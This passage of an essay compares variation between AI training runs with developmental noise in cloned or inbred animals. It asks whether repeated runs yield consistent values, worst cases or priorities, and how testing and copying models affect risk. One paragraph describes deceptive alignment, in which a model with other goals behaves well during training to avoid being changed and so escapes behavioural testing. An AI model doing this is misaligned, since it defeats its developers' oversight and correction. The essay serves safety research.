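Path dependence also seems to vary with the training method. Liu and colleagues gave models political preferences and then trained them further. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of opinions could restore an even split, whatever the model had preferred before, but direct preference optimization on a balanced mixture left the models close to their earlier preferences. The order of the stages can matter too. Han swapped the last two stages of post-training and got a difference 2.5 to 3.2 times as large as the range across three seeds. There was only one model for each order, so some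 of that difference may be due to chance.

These experiments changed the procedure, however, and a model can be sensitive to such changes without varying much between reruns. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay pointed out that all but one in a thousand trillion random starts might lead to the same result, while a hundred steps of slightly different training could still lead to a different one. Biologists similarly distinguish canalization, which is robustness to differences in genes or environment, from developmental stability, which is robustness to an organism's own noise. The argument from developmental noise is about reruns, so evidence that models respond to deliberate changes does not directly support it.

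Another commenter expected the most important path dependence to come from models that influence their own training data. A model's predictions don't change the text it is trained on in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it learns from answers it has generated, much as an animal's habits affect what it experiences.

An urn with one red and one blue ball shows how such feedback can preserve a chance result. The colors stand for two answers that earn the same reward. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color, just as rewarding an answer makes it more likely. After many draws the share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle near 10%, 50% or 90%. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each color, the final share has a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points. If the colors of the added balls instead come from a fixed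 list that is half red and half blue, the share ends close to half in every run. Reinforcement learning is more complicated, but the example suggests that chance matters most when the model begins undecided and the reward doesn't favor either answer.

Chance also leaves traces in pretraining. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites a finding that language models can retain a fingerprint of their random seed. Such a trace need not affect a model's values, just as identical twins' different fingerprints have no bearing on theirs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contributed most and least to learning as training went on. The broad pattern was the same in every run except one in which learning failed. Changing the order of the data may have altered the pattern slightly more than changing the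 starting weights did.

Training can preserve chance differences that arise early, but whether it does so for values probably depends on the training method and on how clearly the data favor one outcome.

### Growing a brain and training a network

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger asks what information it takes to make an intelligent network. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) explains that genes contain something more like growth instructions than a blueprint of the finished brain. These instructions produce a brain only by running, which takes time and energy. Growth and learning happen together, and each stage of growth changes what the brain can learn next. By contrast, an artificial network's structure, including its number of layers and weights, is fixed before it learns anything.

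Two runs of a training program have exactly the same number of artificial neurons in the same arrangement, which removes one important source of differences. Linneweber and colleagues' flies differed widely in their number of dorsal cluster neurons.

But a connection with a weight near zero has little effect, so training still determines which connections matter. The BERT copies had the same structure, yet only some of them learned the shortcut. A fixed structure makes trained networks less comparable to growing brains, but it doesn't mean the networks must turn out alike.

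### Scatter around one outcome, or separate outcomes

Values are expressed in behavior, so comparing them with behavioral traits seems natural. In twin studies, about half of the real variation in basic values is between people who share both genes and a home, though the share is much lower for authoritarianism. These shares don't show how wide the variation among people is, so twins who rank achievement differently may both be decent people.

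One can also read the biology as a reason to expect broadly consistent values. A fly that strays widely still walks back and forth between the stripes, and a slow molly still feeds and hides as mollies do. Developmental noise makes individuals vary around a shared pattern of behavior but rarely produces a different kind of animal. If training runs varied like this, a developer might get a slightly more cautious model and a slightly blunter one, but would hardly ever get a malicious one.

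The exceptions in biology often involve a threshold. Mutant worm embryos either formed an intestine or didn't, depending on a transcript count, and some mice with less Trim28 became obese while others stayed lean. The same amount of noise might have had no visible effect if the animals had been far from a threshold.

An average and a standard deviation can't distinguish these two patterns. If runs' honesty scores follow a bell curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, only about one run in 740 scores 6.2 or less. But the average and standard deviation would be the same if nine runs in ten scored 8.2 and the tenth scored 6.2.

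Language models show both patterns. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine training runs of a 160-million-parameter model on a task with a repeated name. Partway through training, accuracy fell below chance in all nine runs before recovering. The lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% across runs, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Replacing the repeated name reduced the models' preference for the wrong answer in every run, so the dip seems to have had the same cause each time. Random variation affected the depth of the dip, but the runs otherwise followed a common course.

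Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that versions of the same model could fall into separate groups. They made 80 versions of a pretrained model with 0.5 billion parameters by giving its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, then trained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one group still scored near zero and the other scored 25% or above, with 25% being the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or higher. The two groups at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so they weren't just a product of marking answers right or wrong.

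A model three times as large scored around 25% or higher in every run with only 10% questions. More data and larger models can move every run past the threshold where chance stops deciding the outcome. This is encouraging for any value that training clearly rewards. It is less encouraging when two motives would earn the same reward, because there may be no threshold between success and failure during training, and a larger model has no obvious reason to settle on the motive the developer intended. Zhao and colleagues also studied skills rather than values, and they randomized only the last layers, even in the larger model.

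Animals also offer only limited reassurance about training runs, because the variation we see in living species is what remains after selection. Natural selection has had many generations to remove genotypes whose noise often produced disastrous offspring. AI developers have had only a few years to refine their training methods, and they often judge a method by a single run, so it could have a second possible outcome that nobody has seen yet.

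### Four meanings of consistency

Whether variation between runs matters depends on what has to stay the same. Two models could be consistent in any of these senses:

- They have the same average score on a test of values.
- They give the same answer to each question.
- They have the same priorities, so that when two values conflict, both models favor the same one.
- They have the same worst case, so that neither would ever do anything much worse than the other would.

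In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary data five times with different seeds, and the models became more harmful every time. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though some of that gap came from random sampling of the answers. A developer would presumably reject the model at either score.

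Comparing two training runs question by question requires knowing how often a single model's answer changes when the same question is repeated. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) put the same moral scenarios to each of four models repeatedly and found that the models differed substantially in how consistent their judgments were. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise. Two tests of that model will agree on 82% of scenarios (0.9² + 0.1²). If two training runs also agree on 82%, the comparison gives no evidence that they differ.

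Ordinary questions may not reveal a model's priorities. Baines and colleagues' two models said similar things about the charter but acted differently. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they tried to change models' political answers without changing the weights. Among models that ended two-stage training with a Republican preference, one such intervention changed 10% of the answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, but only 2% if the model had been Republican from the start. With three stages, the figures were 15% and 1%. Some of this difference may reflect stronger final preferences in the second group, since "Republican" covered a range of scores. Still, models that look alike in an ordinary test may differ in how they act or in how easily their answers can be changed.

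A model's worst-case behavior is the hardest to measure. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations will pass a test of 1,000 conversations about 90% of the time. In a million conversations with the public, it will do it about a hundred times. A model from another training run that never does it could have the same average, give the same answers and show the same priorities in every test the developer tried.

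If training runs differed the way clones do, the differences would probably do little harm as long as they affected only average scores. But even a small difference in the probability of worst-case behavior could matter a great deal, and we can learn almost nothing about it from a few repeated runs.

### Whether the data leave less to chance than genes do

At two bits per letter, a human genome contains about 0.75 gigabytes of information. The PolyPythia models were trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments, which take up 600 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 800 times as much as the genome. With so much training text, one might expect chance to have little effect on how the models turn out.

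This objection is strong for anything the training text covers well, and it fits the finding that larger models come to make more similar predictions. Some basic abilities also appear at a consistent stage of training. The circuits for continuing a pattern from earlier in the text may be the closest thing a language model has to a body plan, and van der Wal and colleagues noted that they form at about the same stage in models of different sizes.

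But the quantity of data matters less than whether the data distinguish between outcomes. If honesty and pleasing the user lead to the same answer in a million examples, those examples don't determine which one the model will favor when the two conflict. A few examples of such conflicts could do more to determine that, as the small change to Baines and colleagues' data suggests. More text also can't help if the text teaches a bad value, because the runs may then all produce models with that value.

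### Testing runs and discarding the bad ones

Developers can reject a bad training run, much as breeders can cull animals with a bad temperament. This works well for faults that a test can detect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned. In five of them, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

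If 2.3% of runs are dangerous and a test catches 90% of them without rejecting any safe ones, only about 0.23% of the runs that pass are dangerous. But if the test can't tell dangerous runs from safe ones, the figure stays at 2.3% no matter how many runs the developer tests.

Hubinger was concerned with such a case, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model has other goals and behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Its behavior in training would be indistinguishable from that of a model that really wants to do what its developers intend, so developers could not separate the two by sorting runs by behavior and would have to examine the models' inner workings.

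Path dependence could make testing easier. If early accidents last, a test halfway through training may predict how the finished model will behave, as a molly's swimming in its first week helped to predict its swimming in the tenth. A developer could start several runs, drop the bad ones early and finish only one. If later training overwrites early accidents, an early test is less useful, but the finished models should also differ less. Hebbar and Hubinger were unsure that this trade-off always exists, and training could be consistent both over time and between runs.

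### One run and a million copies

Cloned animals each develop separately, with their own chance variations, but developers can copy a finished model's weights exactly, so a million users may all be talking to the product of one training run. Why should it matter whether another run would have turned out differently?

Suppose a measure of harmfulness follows a bell curve across training runs, and a model is dangerous if it scores more than two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of runs would then produce a dangerous model. The chance that ten independent runs produce at least one is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. The table compares three ways of supplying a million copies.

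| How the copies arise | Average number dangerous | Chance that at least one is dangerous | Chance that all are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, copied a million times | 23,000 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Ten runs, each copied 100,000 times | 23,000 | 21% | practically 0 |
| A million separate runs | 23,000 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

The average number of dangerous copies is the same in every row. A million separate runs would almost certainly produce about 23,000 dangerous models, while copying the model from one run a million times gives a 97.7% chance that none are dangerous and a 2.3% chance that all are. A genotype with uniform offspring faces a similar all-or-nothing risk, which is why bet-hedging can be advantageous. Copies of a dangerous model would not all cause harm at once, since they receive different requests, but they would all have the same tendency to cause it.

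A large advantage of copying a model is that whatever testers learn about the original also applies to its copies, whereas a careful study of one mouse reveals much less about its littermates. Once developers have examined a model thoroughly, it matters much less how models from other training runs would have behaved. Variation between runs matters before that, when developers don't yet know which kind of model they have, and again when they train a replacement and hope the old results still apply.

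The 21% also assumes that runs fail independently. If a flaw in the shared data made all ten fail together or not at all, the chance of a dangerous model among them would be 2.3%. The spread between runs matters even more. With the same average and threshold, doubling the standard deviation would raise the share of dangerous runs from 2.3% to about 16%, while halving it would lower the share to about 3 in 100,000. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

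### Borrowing a method from biology

Biologists measured how much genotypes differ in their variability by testing many flies from each of many inbred lines. A similar experiment with AI would use several training methods, repeat each one several times from the start of pretraining, and give every finished model the same moral dilemmas more than once. Researchers could then separate differences between methods from differences between runs of one method, and both from inconsistency in a single model's answers.

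For example, researchers could record the percentage of dilemmas in which a model puts honesty ahead of kindness. Suppose the variance in that percentage is 60 between methods, 15 between runs of the same method and 5 between tests of the same model. The choice of method would then account for four times as much variance as luck in training. If the first two figures were swapped, a developer who copied a successful method exactly could still get a model with quite different priorities. Such an experiment would have to use small models, and even then it could easily miss rare failures.

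Studies of models' values and self-image often don't repeat training runs. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compared 30 fine-tuned models, all trained with one seed. The effects were similar across five base models, so they are unlikely to be a fluke of one run, but this doesn't show how much reruns of any one model would differ. For *SHARD* (2026), a method of safety training, retraining every model with several seeds would have been too expensive. The researchers instead generated new answers from the same trained models five times, and acknowledged that this was no substitute. Their test measures how much each trained model's answers vary, just as testing one fly five times measures how much that fly's behavior varies.

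We can't infer from biology whether training runs will produce consistent values. Genetically identical animals differ a lot in some traits and not at all in others, and changing a single gene can alter how much they vary. Someone could cite the flies, which differ widely in how often they turn left, to argue that values will be inconsistent, or the armadillos, which all had seven neck vertebrae, to argue the opposite. Only repeated training runs can show how much a model's honesty varies.
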